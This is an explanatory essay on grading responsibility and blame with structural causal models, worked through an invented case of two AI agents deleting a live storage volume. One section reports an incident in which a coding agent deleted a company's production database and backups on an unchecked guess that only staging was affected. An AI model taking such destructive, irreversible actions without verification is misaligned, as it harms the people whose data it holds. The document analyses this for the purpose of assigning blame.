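# Grading responsibility and blame in causal models when an AI agent's beliefs are uncertain

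## The causal models and the example used throughout

Degrees of responsibility and blame are numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how strongly an action bears on a bad outcome. They are calculated using structural causal models, which describe an episode as a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used these models in the early 2000s to define when one event causes another. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) used that definition to define degrees of responsibility and blame. The degree of responsibility depends on how close the action came to deciding the outcome, and the degree of blame also depends on what the agent thought likely beforehand. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) added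 a degree of blameworthiness, which measures how much the action raised the probability of the outcome.

Researchers on AI agents still build on this work. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes structural causal models as its foundation and computes equilibrium strategies for agents that weigh their rewards against the responsibility they would incur. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that assigning responsibility for a harm requires evidence of what each party causally contributed and what it knew, or should reasonably have known, beforehand.

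A grade of responsibility or blame applies to a particular action and a particular outcome. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers 2023) calls the subject "responsibility for consequences" and sets aside the kind that comes with a role, such as a captain's responsibility for everything that happens on the ship. How blameworthy someone is for an action depends on which outcome is being graded. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone standing beside a lever. If he leaves it alone, six people die; if he pulls it, five of them die anyway and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. He leaves it alone. On their account, he is blameworthy to some degree for the sixth death but not at all for the other five, which he could not have prevented.

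### Two puzzles for yes-or-no causation

Why bother with degrees at all? Chockler and Halpern start from an election with eleven voters, which Mr. B wins. If the vote is 6–5, each of his six supporters decided the result, since he would have lost had any one of them switched. If the vote is 11–0, no single supporter decided anything. A test that asks only whether the outcome would have happened without this one vote finds six causes in the close election and none in the landslide, which is absurd, because somebody's votes elected him. Halpern and Pearl's more permissive definition repairs this by counting all eleven as causes. But then a voter in the landslide gets exactly the same verdict as a voter in the close race, and it seems wrong to hold the two equally responsible. (Chockler and Halpern's remedy is to count how many other votes would have to change before this one became decisive.)

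The other puzzle concerns a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets and nine hold blanks, but none of the men knows which rifle is live. They all fire and the prisoner dies. One man clearly killed him and the other nine did not. Yet all ten made the same choice on the same information, and each had, as far as he could tell, a one in ten chance of being the killer. Refining the causal verdict cannot capture what the ten have in common, because it lies in their beliefs. The degree of blame captures it by averaging each man's degree of responsibility over the situations he considered possible.

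### Two agents and one storage volume

The following example involves both difficulties. Two AI maintenance agents, A and B, look after a company's cloud storage, and each can delete a volume (a virtual disk). The volume is live if it holds records the company has nowhere else. If it is live and at least one agent deletes it, the company loses those records. In fact the volume is live, and both agents delete it at the same moment. The example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and none of the calculations on it come from a published source.

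Four variables describe it, each with the value 0 or 1:

- T is 1 if the volume is live.
- A is 1 if agent A deletes the volume.
- B is 1 if agent B deletes the volume.
- L is 1 if the company loses the records.

The equation for the loss is

L = T AND (A OR B).

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares the equals sign in such an equation to an assignment in a programming language. The values on the right determine the value on the left, but not the reverse. If a disk failure destroyed the records, L would be 1, but we could not infer from that whether either agent had deleted anything.

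T, A and B also need equations, but the story doesn't include their causes, which are whatever made the volume live and whatever led each agent to delete or hold back. Modellers represent such causes with background variables, called exogenous variables. The variables that have equations are called endogenous. With t, a and b as the background variables, the remaining equations are T = t, A = a and B = b.

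A context assigns a value to every background variable. Chockler and Halpern assume, as most papers in this literature do, that no variable depends on itself through a loop, so a context and the equations together determine exactly one value for every variable. In the example, the actual context is u = (1, 1, 1), in the order t, a, b. The equations then give T = 1, A = 1, B = 1 and therefore L = 1.

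The equations are deterministic, but deletion requests sometimes fail. The simpler way to model this is to add a background variable for whether the request goes through and assign probabilities to its values. The chance of failure could instead be written into the equation for L, but Halpern warns that this leads to rather complicated definitions.

A causal model M is a pair (S, F). The signature S lists the background variables, the endogenous variables and the possible values of each. F contains one equation for each endogenous variable. A causal setting (M, u) is a model M together with a context u, and (M, u) ⊨ L = 1 means that L = 1 is true in that setting.

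### Interventions and the but-for test

To find out what would have happened if agent A had held back, we edit the model with an intervention, which replaces the equation for a variable with a fixed value and leaves every other equation unchanged. The intervention A ← 0 replaces A = a with A = 0 and produces a new model, M_{A ← 0}. The formula [A ← 0](L = 1) means that the company would lose the records even if A held back.

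Intervening to stop A from deleting the volume is different from learning that A did not delete it. If one faulty clean-up script drove both agents, learning that A had not deleted the volume would be evidence that B had not either. The intervention changes what A does without providing evidence about B, which still deletes the volume.

A but-for cause is an event without which, all else being left to run its course, the outcome would not have occurred. Halpern describes the but-for test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases. In symbols, X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome φ in (M, u) if X = x and φ are both true there, and X has some other possible value x′ such that

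(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] ¬φ,

where ¬φ means that φ is false. Here are the results for the deletion, all in the actual context:

| Intervention | Does the company lose the records? |
| --- | --- |
| A ← 0 | Yes, because B still deletes |
| B ← 0 | Yes, because A still deletes |
| A ← 0 and B ← 0 | No |
| T ← 0 | No |

Neither deletion is a but-for cause. Apart from the loss itself, the only fact in the model that passes the but-for test alone is that the volume was live, which doesn't much help a company find out which agent to fix. Halpern's stock example has the same form: lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either is enough to burn it down. Such outcomes are overdetermined, meaning they had more than one sufficient cause. Halpern and Pearl's definition counts both the lightning and the match as actual causes, and it counts both deletions for the same reason.

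Four variables are enough for the deletion example because A's and B's requests reach the volume at the same moment. If A's request had arrived first, the model would need two more variables and an equation relating them, as in an example that Chockler and Halpern discuss. Two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. A model with variables only for the two throws and the shattering treats the children symmetrically and makes both throws causes, although intuitively Suzy broke the bottle. To give that answer, the model needs a variable for whether each rock hits the bottle and an equation under which Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's does not.

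A causal verdict is always relative to a model. Halpern regards this as an advantage because it moves the argument to which model better represents the world. Some modeling choices affect only what can count as a cause. Someone who regards a live volume as a mere condition, much as lawyers treat the oxygen in a fire, can make T a background variable. T can then no longer count as a cause, but agent A's grades stay the same. Other choices leave out something needed to answer a question. The example has no variable for a confirmation prompt, so it can't be used to test whether the lack of a prompt caused the loss.

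### What agent A believed

Everything so far concerns what happened, but blame also depends on what the agent thought might happen. Chockler and Halpern distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. An agent may be unsure about the situation, as when a doctor doesn't know whether a patient has high blood pressure. The model represents this as uncertainty about the context. An agent may also be unsure how the world works, as when the doctor doesn't know whether a drug harms people with high blood pressure. This is uncertainty about the equations.

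OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes a deletion by a coding agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 through the programming tool Cursor. It deleted the data with a single request to the cloud host, Railway. Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, prints the request, which calls a function named volumeDelete with the volume's ID.

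When the founder asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, a copy for testing. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reproduces the statement. The agent had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's ID, which is a fact about the situation. Nor had it read Railway's documentation on how volumes work across environments, which would have told it something about the equations. The same documentation mentions that wiping a volume deletes its backups, because Railway stored them in the volume. (The founder later confirmed that the company had its data back. Whether a statement written after the event reports anything the agent believed before it is a separate and difficult question.)

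An epistemic state represents both kinds of uncertainty as a pair (K, Pr). K is the set of causal settings (M, u) that an agent considers possible before acting, each made up of a causal model M and a context u, and Pr is a probability distribution over K. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a utility function to account for the utility an agent would have given up by acting differently. An agent that was unsure of the equations would have more than one model M in K, perhaps one in which deleting a volume destroys the backups and one in which it leaves them intact. As Halpern points out, a modeller can always move that uncertainty into the context instead, by adding a background variable that determines which equation holds.

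In the shared example, agent A is certain of the equation, under which deleting a live volume destroys the records, so K contains a single model and A is uncertain only about the context. Before acting, A gives probability q to the volume being live and, independently, probability p to B deleting it. The base values are q = 0.2 and p = 0.5. Independence would fail if A thought that B checked volumes before deleting them, because p would then have to be lower for a live volume than for a dead one.

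That leaves four cases. A's own background variable, a, plays no part in them, because an intervention on A overrides it.

| Case | A's probability | Base value | Loss if A deletes? | Loss if A holds back? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live, B deletes | qp | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Live, B holds back | q(1 − p) | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| Not live, B deletes | (1 − q)p | 0.4 | No | No |
| Not live, B holds back | (1 − q)(1 − p) | 0.4 | No | No |

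A therefore gives probability 0.8 to the possibility that anyone could delete the volume without harm. A's choice makes a difference only if the volume is live and B does not delete it, a case to which A gives probability 0.1. The case that actually occurred is in the top row, and A also gave it probability 0.1.

### From the model to a grade

Grading starts with the model's variables and equations and with the context, meaning what happened. The degree of responsibility depends on whether the action was an actual cause and, if so, how far it was from deciding the outcome. Grading blame or blameworthiness then requires choosing between the agent's own beliefs and those it should have had, estimating the chosen beliefs, and computing the degree from them. If the context or the beliefs can't be determined from the record, the result should be reported as a range.

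Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say in a footnote that they ignore the problem of free will and assume that agents always have choices. Beckers accepts that moral responsibility requires control, but for current AI systems he uses what he calls a more mundane form of the requirement, in which any action that results from the correct operation of the program counts as under the system's control. On that reading, both deletions were under the agents' control if the two agents were running as built. An action that came from a malfunction would need separate treatment.

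The grades do not determine legal liability either. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle worth $100. The rocks hit simultaneously, and either one alone would have broken it. Their measure gives each thrower a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but this does not limit each thrower's liability to $50. A standard principle of American tort law is that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury, and under joint and several liability the owner can recover the whole $100 from Suzy if Billy cannot pay.

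## How to grade responsibility by how close an action was to being decisive

An action has a degree of responsibility above zero only if it was an actual cause of the outcome. Neither deletion in the shared example was a but-for cause, but both are actual causes under Halpern and Pearl's test, which lets us change other facts about the case before applying the but-for test. The degree of responsibility depends on how many facts we have to change.

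### The original test

Write X = x for the event under test and φ for the outcome. We start by dividing the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W. Z contains X and the variables through which X might affect the outcome. W contains the others, which we may set to values they did not actually have. Such a setting, W ← w, is a contingency. In the original version of the test, which Chockler and Halpern use, X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if all of these conditions hold for some choice of Z, W and w:

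- AC1: X = x and φ are both true in (M, u).
- AC2(a): X has another possible value x′ such that [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. Under the contingency, changing X prevents the outcome.
- AC2(b): [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z\*] φ for every subset Z′ of the other variables in Z, where z\* stands for their actual values. If X keeps its actual value, the outcome still occurs under the contingency, even when we put any of the variables in Z back to what they actually were.
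- AC3: the cause contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, throwing a rock and sneezing would count as a cause of a broken bottle.

To test whether agent A's deletion is an actual cause, we put B in W and set it to 0. AC1 holds because A deleted the volume and the company lost the records. AC2(a) holds because nobody deletes the volume if A doesn't either. AC2(b) holds because A's deletion destroys the records without B's, and T and L already have their actual values. AC3 holds trivially because A's deletion is a single event. A's deletion is therefore an actual cause, and so is B's, by the same argument with the agents swapped.

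AC2(b) doesn't affect that result, but it distinguishes Suzy from Billy when Suzy's rock arrives first. The finer model of their story has variables for whether each rock hits. To test Billy's throw in this model, we suppose that Suzy doesn't throw. The bottle then breaks if Billy throws and survives if he doesn't, so AC2(a) holds. But AC2(b) requires the bottle to break even when we restore the fact that Billy's rock never hit it. With Suzy not throwing and Billy's rock not hitting, the bottle doesn't break, so Billy's throw fails AC2(b). Chockler and Halpern report that no other choice of Z and W satisfies both conditions.

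### Two revisions

The original test counts some events as causes even though they clearly had no effect. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) retells a counterexample from Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies if one man loads a gun and a second man fires it, or if a third man loads and fires his own. In the actual case, the first man loads the gun, the second doesn't fire, and the third kills the prisoner. The original test counts the first man's loading as a cause of death because it lets us consider a contingency in which the second man fires and the third doesn't, and there the prisoner dies only if the first man loaded the gun.

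Halpern and Pearl's 2005 update tightens AC2(b) by requiring the outcome to occur even if we apply only part of the contingency and let the remaining variables in W follow their equations. If we remove only the third man's shot, the second man still holds his fire and the prisoner lives, so the loader is no longer a cause. Under the original test, every cause is a single event. Halpern and Pearl claimed that this remained true under the update, but Halpern (2008) showed in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that it does not.

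The more drastic revision came later. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, no longer allows contingencies that depart from what happened. We may hold other variables at their actual values while we change X, but we may not give them new ones. AC2 shrinks to a single condition,

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w\*] ¬φ,

where w\* is the actual value of W. AC2(b) becomes redundant, since keeping both X and W as they were changes nothing. Suzy's throw still passes: hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit, take away her throw, and the bottle survives. Billy's throw fails much more quickly than before, because no fact that we could hold fixed would make his throw matter.

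Under the modified test, we cannot suppose that B didn't delete the volume, because it did, so A's deletion alone is not a cause. Neither is B's, for the same reason. Changing both actions would save the records, but changing only one would not, so the cause is the pair A = 1 and B = 1, and each deletion is part of it. Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under the modified test is also a cause under the two older versions, but the converse is false. The modified test also excludes the man who loaded the unfired gun, who is a cause under the original test.

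### The degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of responsibility of X = x for φ as 0 if X = x is not a cause of φ, and otherwise as

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of variables in W that must take a non-actual value for AC2 to hold. A but-for cause needs no changes, so k = 0 and the degree is 1.

In the election that Mr. B wins 11–0, five of his other supporters must switch before any one vote decides the result, so each supporter has degree 1/6. If he wins 6–5, each of his supporters has degree 1 and each of his opponents has degree 0. If he wins 1001–0, each supporter has degree 1/501. In the deletion example, A's deletion becomes pivotal with one change, which is that B holds back, so A has degree 1/2, and so does B.

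The degrees of responsibility for an outcome have no fixed total. If six voters each have degree 1, their degrees add up to 6. In the deletion example, each deletion has degree 1/2, and the fact that the volume was live has degree 1 because it is a but-for cause, so the total is 2. An agent also gets a higher degree if it needed an accomplice. If destroying the records had required both deletions, each would have been a but-for cause with degree 1, rather than the 1/2 it gets when either agent could have done all the damage alone. Chockler and Halpern's example is a bottle that takes two rocks to break.

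That makes sense as a measure of redundancy, though it looks perverse as a measure of guilt. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree to measure fault tolerance. If any one of three states is enough to satisfy a specification, each has degree 1/3, and the system can survive the failure of two of them. A company reading A's grade this way would learn that stopping A would not have been enough without one further change.

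### When the cause is a set of events

Halpern's 2015 paper does not state a formula for responsibility under the modified test, but one of its proofs suggests one. Halpern takes an event from a cause made up of n events and changes the other n − 1 to form a contingency for the original test. A natural degree of responsibility for an event is therefore 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest cause that contains it. The proof also implies that this degree is never higher than the original one, 1/(k + 1), because k, the smallest number of changes the original test needs, is at most n − 1.

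In the deletion example, the smallest cause containing A = 1 has two members, so A again has responsibility 1/2. In the 11–0 election, Mr. B loses if any six supporters switch, so any six form a cause and each supporter has responsibility 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each supporter alone is a cause and has responsibility 1.

The two methods give different grades in other cases. Halpern discusses an election, which he credits to Livengood, in which one candidate beats another 17–2 and a third candidate gets no votes. Under the older tests, even the two people who voted for the runner-up are causes of the winner's victory. If eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate, the count would have been 9–2–8, and one of the runner-up's voters could then have produced a tie by switching to the third candidate too. Because eight other votes must change first, a voter who opposed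 the winner gets 1/9. A supporter gets only slightly more, 1/8. Under the modified test, the opponents get 0.

The modified test has done better so far, but *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour's review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name, describes a case where it does worse. A gang leader orders an obedient follower to join him in shooting someone. Both fire, and either shot is enough to kill. Without the leader there would have been no order and no second shot, so the leader is a but-for cause. Under the modified test, the follower's shot is neither a cause nor part of one, even if the follower's obedience is only probable. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result "morally intolerable".

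| Event | Original test | Modified test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's deletion | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A winning vote, 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| A winning vote, 6–5 | 1 | 1 |
| Loading the gun that nobody fired | 1/3 | 0 |
| A vote for the loser, 17–2–0 | 1/9 | 0 |
| The obedient follower's shot | 1/2 | 0 |

(The papers give only the causal verdicts for the last three rows. The numbers come from applying the two formulas.)

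Rosenberg and Glymour concede that the modified test gives the right answer for machines. If one stuck component makes another misbehave, replacing the first repairs both. The same holds for software agents when the question is what to fix. If agent B deleted the volume only because A told it to, correcting A would have saved the records, and B's grade of 0 correctly reflects that. But the grade is a poor guide to whether B should have refused. Rival definitions of causation, such as the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, add to the disagreement about cases like these.

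### How the choice of model changes the grade

In the example of Suzy and Billy throwing rocks, Suzy's degree of responsibility depends on the model. In the simple model, which leaves out the hits, her throw becomes pivotal if Billy doesn't throw. That is one change, so her degree is 1/2. In the finer model, we can leave Billy's throw in place and hold fixed the fact that his rock didn't hit. Suzy's throw is then pivotal without any changes to the actual values, so her degree is 1.

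Chockler and Halpern are uneasy about that second calculation. It relies on a setting in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy does, but his rock misses the intact bottle, even though the story says his aim is perfect. They therefore consider a version of the test that uses only allowable settings. If we rule out this setting, we have to suppose that Billy didn't throw, so Suzy's degree returns to 1/2 and Billy's remains 0.

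If we rule out the same situation under the modified test, Suzy's throw is no longer a cause by itself. Instead, the two throws are a joint cause, so the 1/n rule would give Suzy and Billy 1/2 each. Halpern considers the joint verdict inappropriate and replies that a world in which Billy misses is not so abnormal after all. Rosenberg and Glymour accuse him of assuming whatever the right answer requires. Their criticism is reasonable, at least for grades, because a modeller who decides which contingencies are implausible after seeing the results can choose between 1/2 and 1 for Suzy. It would be safer to fix the list of implausible contingencies beforehand.

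The wording of the definition matters too. In *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler (2016) describes k as the size of the smallest contingency. Read literally, this counts variables that we only hold at their actual values, so Suzy's responsibility would be 1/2 in the finer model even if we ruled nothing out. In the hardware models Chockler has in mind, the internal variables typically don't depend on one another, so holding one fixed has no effect and the two wordings give the same result.

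The deletion example can be changed in the same way. Suppose the company's incident log has separate fields for "A alone destroyed the records", "B alone destroyed the records" and "both did", and the modeller turns each field into a variable. The loss occurs if any of the three is true. We can hold "A alone" and "B alone" at their actual value, false, and suppose that A didn't delete the volume. "Both did" then becomes false and the records survive. A's degree of responsibility has risen from 1/2 to 1, although neither agent acted differently.

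Halpern defends this result for a forest fire with the same structure. He argues that including the mechanism in the model suggests that we care about how the fire came about, not just whether it happened. That is reasonable if we are asking why both deletions went through, but if we are asking why the company lost its records, the extra fields are a distraction. The contingency is then as odd as Billy's miss, because B deletes a live volume alone while "B alone" stays false.

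Merging variables can also change a grade. Chockler and Halpern redescribe the 11–0 election with one variable for the first voter and another that records how each of the other ten voted. Changing only that second variable is enough to make the first vote pivotal, so the first voter's degree of responsibility rises from 1/6 to 1/2.

### Criticality and weights

A voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both have degree 1. In each case the vote decided the result, but the second voter has 99 others to point to. Chockler and Halpern accept that their measure cannot distinguish the two, and say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for it. (They mention an alternative based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors.)

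They also offer a weighted version. Each variable X gets a weight wt(X), and the degree of responsibility becomes

wt(X) / (wt(W) + wt(X)),

where wt(W) is the total weight of the lightest set of variables that we have to change. If every weight is 1, this is the same as 1/(k + 1). Weights can correct for the merged voters, but the right weight for the merged variable is not the obvious one. Giving it a weight of 10, for its ten voters, yields 1/11 for the first voter. To recover 1/6 we have to give it a weight of 5, the number of votes that must change, so we need to know the answer before we can set the weight.

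Chockler and Halpern introduce the weights with an example in which one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100 pounds, and the porch collapses. In the published paper, they give the porch's capacity as 999 pounds, assign each person degree 1/2, and suggest that the person with the larger load should bear more responsibility. These numbers do not fit the definition, because the loads total 1,000 pounds and the porch would have held if either person had stayed away. Each load is therefore a but-for cause with degree 1. Both weighted degrees are also 1, because nothing else has to change and so wt(W) is 0.

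The example works if the porch can bear only 99 pounds. Either load alone would then bring it down, so each person's unweighted degree of responsibility is 1/2. With the loads as weights, the first person gets 900/(100 + 900) = 0.9 and the second gets 100/(900 + 100) = 0.1. The error in the original example shows a limit of the weighted version, which gives the larger contributor more responsibility only when the outcome is overdetermined.

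Halpern's example of a polluted river shows what happens between those extremes. One company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant, another dumps 60, and the fish die. Under the original test, the grades depend on how much it takes to kill the fish:

| Amount that kills the fish | Company that dumped 100 kg | Company that dumped 60 kg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 kg | 1 | 1 |
| 80 kg | 1 | 0 or 1/2 |
| 50 kg | 1/2 | 1/2 |

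The uncertain entry depends on what the larger polluter could have done. If it could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing, the smaller company's pollution never makes a difference. If it could have dumped 50, the smaller company's 60 kilograms would have been decisive, and its degree of responsibility is 1/2. Halpern doubts that a company's status as a cause should depend on what amounts its neighbour might have dumped. Under the modified test it doesn't, and the smaller company's degree is 0, although the law would typically count it as a contributing cause. He suggests leaving such cases to the degree of blame, which takes into account what the smaller company thought its neighbour might be dumping.

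### The cost of computing a grade

The deletion example takes a few lines of arithmetic, but the work can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Under the modified test, each variable other than X might be held fixed or left to follow its equation, so forty such variables give 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion. Checking a proposed combination is quick, which puts the problem in the class that computer scientists call NP. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the modified test is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in that class. No known method avoids an exponential search in the worst case.

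The older tests can be harder still because AC2(b) adds a second search inside the first. For each proposed contingency, we must also check that the outcome still occurs under every way of restoring the other variables. Under the original test, this extra difficulty disappears if every variable has only two values, but Aleksandrowicz and colleagues show that under the updated test it remains even then. When a cause can contain several events, we must also show that no smaller set would suffice.

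Computing a degree of responsibility requires solving several of these hard decision problems in sequence. Chockler and Halpern's algorithm finds k by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, solving one problem at each step, so a model with a thousand variables needs only about ten steps. The degree of blame requires the same calculation for every causal setting that the agent considered possible. These calculations are independent, so a computer can run them in parallel, but a thousand settings still require a thousand calculations.

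These are worst-case results. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, which applies the degree of responsibility to checking programs, identifies special cases that are much easier and feasible in practice. For the general problem, Chockler considers the full computation infeasible for all but very small systems. The usual remedy is to look only for causes whose degree of responsibility meets a chosen threshold. If we care only about degrees of 1/3 or more, we never have to change more than two other variables. In a model with a thousand other two-valued variables that do not affect one another, this leaves about 500,000 contingencies to check. IBM's hardware verification platform, RuleBase, instead uses a one-pass approximation to mark the causes of a failed check on the recorded trace. Chockler says this approximation matches the exact answer on all but contrived examples.

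Someone grading an AI agent from a long log of its actions could also make the model smaller by merging many steps into one variable. That saves computation, but it can triple a grade, as in the example of the merged voters.

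## How to grade blame as expected responsibility

Agent A's degree of responsibility for the lost records is 1/2, whatever A believed when it deleted the volume, because the calculation uses only the actual context. To find the degree of blame, we work out the degree of responsibility the action would have had in each situation the agent considered possible, then average these degrees, weighting each by the probability the agent assigned to that situation.

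In Chockler and Halpern's notation, the degree of blame of setting X to x for an outcome φ, relative to an epistemic state (K, Pr), is

db(K, Pr, X ← x, φ) = Σ dr((M_{X ← x}, u), X = x, φ) · Pr((M, u)),

where dr is the degree of responsibility and the sum runs over every causal setting (M, u) in K. A setting adds nothing to the sum if the outcome would not occur there, or if it would occur but the action would not be a cause of it. If K contains only the actual setting, blame is the same as responsibility.

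The intervention X ← x is needed because K describes what the agent considered possible before it acted, and in some of those settings the agent would not have acted without the intervention. Halpern introduces the idea with a forest fire that has three equally likely contexts. In the first, lightning strikes and nobody drops a match. In the second, there is both lightning and a match, and either would have been enough to start the fire. In the third, the fire needs both. Without the intervention, the match's degrees of responsibility are 0, 1/2 and 1, which average 1/2. That average is right for an investigator who doesn't know whether the arsonist dropped a match. But for an arsonist who is about to drop one, the intervention makes the first context the same as the second, so the degrees are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and the formula gives 2/3.

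Halpern allows the probabilities to come from a coin toss, statistics or the agent's subjective beliefs, whereas Chockler takes Pr to describe the agent's epistemic state rather than actual probabilities. Anyone applying the formula must separately choose whether to use the agent's own beliefs or those it should have had.

### The marksmen and Suzy

Each marksman in the firing squad knows that all ten men will fire, and he considers ten situations possible, one for each rifle that could be the live one. If his own rifle is the live one, his shot is a but-for cause of the death and has degree of responsibility 1. In the other nine situations, it has degree 0. If he considers all ten equally likely, his degree of blame is

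1 × 1/10 + 0 × 9/10 = 1/10.

The same goes for every man in the squad, although one of them has responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0.

More generally, a marksman's degree of blame is the probability he assigns to having the live rifle, even if that probability is badly wrong. A man with the live rifle who is certain that it holds blanks has responsibility 1 and blame 0, while a man with blanks who is certain that his rifle is live has responsibility 0 and blame 1. Total blame isn't fixed either, so ten men who were each certain that they had the live rifle would have a total blame of 10 for one death.

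Chockler and Halpern give a less contrived case of responsibility without blame, adapted from the probability theorist Glenn Shafer. A child pokes at the trigger of a gun out of curiosity, and the shot kills his father. The child's degree of responsibility is 1, but if he had no idea that this could happen, his degree of blame is 0. An agent that takes a risk and is lucky has blame without responsibility. If the storage volume had turned out not to be live, A would have had no responsibility, because the company would have lost nothing, but A's degree of blame would have been the same. A company could therefore use the degree of blame, but not the degree of responsibility, to grade near misses.

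The marksmen's degrees of responsibility are all 0 or 1. Suzy's rock-throwing also involves values in between. Chockler and Halpern suppose that Billy sometimes throws extra hard, in which case the two rocks hit the bottle together. Before throwing, Suzy considers four situations equally likely:

| Situation | Suzy's responsibility | If we rule out Billy missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Billy has already broken the bottle | 0 | 0 |
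| Billy throws extra hard and the rocks hit together | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Suzy's rock hits first | 1 | 1/2 |
| Billy doesn't throw | 1 | 1 |
| Average (degree of blame) | 5/8 | 1/2 |

Ruling out the contingency in which Billy throws and misses lowers Suzy's blame only from 5/8 to 1/2, because it affects just one of the four situations.

The first row, where the outcome has already happened, is easy to mishandle because Chockler and Halpern's introduction describes the degree of blame as ignoring such situations. Their calculation keeps this one in the average, with its full probability of 1/4 and a degree of responsibility of 0. Dropping it and rescaling the other three would raise Suzy's blame from 5/8 to 5/6. Their calculation therefore gives a lower grade to an agent that thought the damage was probably already done, and rescaling would remove that reduction.

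### The formula for the deletion

For the deletion example, we need A's degree of responsibility in each of the four cases that A considered possible.

| Case | A's probability | A's responsibility if it deletes | Contribution at base values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live, B deletes | qp | 1/2 | 0.05 |
| Live, B holds back | q(1 − p) | 1 | 0.10 |
| Not live, B deletes | (1 − q)p | 0 | 0 |
| Not live, B holds back | (1 − q)(1 − p) | 0 | 0 |

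Adding the contributions gives

qp/2 + q(1 − p) = q(1 − p/2).

At the base values of q = 0.2 and p = 0.5, A's degree of blame is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. The modified test of causation, with the 1/n rule, gives the same formula. Halpern suggests a variant for some purposes, in which the degree of responsibility is 1/2ᵏ instead of 1/(k + 1). This variant also gives the same formula, because k is always 0 or 1 here and the two expressions are equal for those values.

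The factor q is the probability that A's deletion would destroy anything. The other factor, 1 − p/2, is the degree of responsibility A should expect if the volume is live, where p is the probability that B deletes the volume too. Even if A is certain that B will delete it, this factor falls only to 1/2, so A's blame always lies between q/2 and q. A's belief about the volume therefore affects its blame much more than its belief about B does. If A had known that the volume was live, its blame would have been 0.75 rather than 0.15.

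If A doesn't regard the two uncertainties as independent, p must be the probability that B deletes the volume given that it is live. Suppose A thinks B usually checks first and would delete a live volume only one time in ten. A's blame is then 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. A's confidence in B's caution raises A's blame, because A then has to assign a higher probability to being the only one doing the damage.

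We treat uncertainty about the equations in the same way. Suppose A gives probability r to the model we have been using and 1 − r to one in which the backups survive, so that the company loses nothing. A's degree of responsibility is 0 in every case in the second model. If A's beliefs about the model are independent of its other beliefs, its blame is rq(1 − p/2), or 0.075 when r is 1/2.

### Before and after the outcome

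The degree of blame averages responsibility using the agent's probabilities from before it acted, but the same average can be taken with later ones. Chockler and Halpern show the difference with another of Shafer's cases. Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises a neighbour's risk of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs the neighbour $300. The neighbour catches a cold, and the question is how much Joe should pay.

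Their model divides people into three groups, assuming contact with someone who has a cold:

- 20% catch a cold whether or not Joe sprays.
- 10% catch a cold only if Joe sprays.
- 70% don't catch a cold either way.

Nobody knows which group the neighbour belongs to. Before the outcome is known, there is a 10% chance that spraying will make the difference, so Joe's blame is 0.1. Chockler and Halpern don't state this figure, but it follows from their expected costs. The neighbour's expected loss is $60 without spraying and $90 with it, a difference of $30, or 0.1 × $300.

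Once the neighbour has a cold, we can rule out the group that never catches one. He is twice as likely to belong to the group that would have caught a cold anyway as to the group for which spraying was decisive, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Joe's degree of responsibility is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. His blame is therefore 1/3, and the damage is $100. (The statistics alone don't settle this figure. The model also assumes that spraying never protects anyone from a cold, and without that assumption we would get only a range.)

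Chockler and Halpern's preprint swaps "former" and "latter" at this step, and the published paper repeats the mistake. Taken literally, the sentence means that spraying caused the cold if the neighbour would have caught one anyway, and did not cause it if he caught one only because of the spraying, which would make Joe's blame 2/3. The stated answer of 1/3 requires the opposite reading, which is also the sensible one.

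The answer also depends on treating the neighbour's susceptibility as a background variable. If it were endogenous, we could change it under the original test of causation. We could then suppose that a neighbour who would have caught a cold anyway was instead one who catches a cold only if Joe sprays. Spraying would be decisive after this one change, so its degree of responsibility would be 1/2 instead of 0. Joe's blame would then be 0.2 before the outcome and 2/3 after it. This problem doesn't arise under the modified test, where we can't give the variable a new value.

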